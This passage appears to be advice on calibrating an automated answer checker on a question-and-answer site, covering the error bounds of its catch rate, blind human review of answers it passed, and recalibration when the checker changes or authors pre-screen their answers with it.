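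That estimate rests on only three errors, and the true catch rate could be between about 57 and 92 per cent. To narrow the range, people should spend most of their extra hours on the answers that the checker passed. They should read these without seeing the checker's verdict, since knowing that it found nothing wrong can incline them to agree. Where they can, they should run the code or look up the source, because readers who judge an answer by how it looks may miss the same errors as the machine. They have to repeat the calibration when the site changes its checker, and again when authors start running that checker on their answers before posting them.
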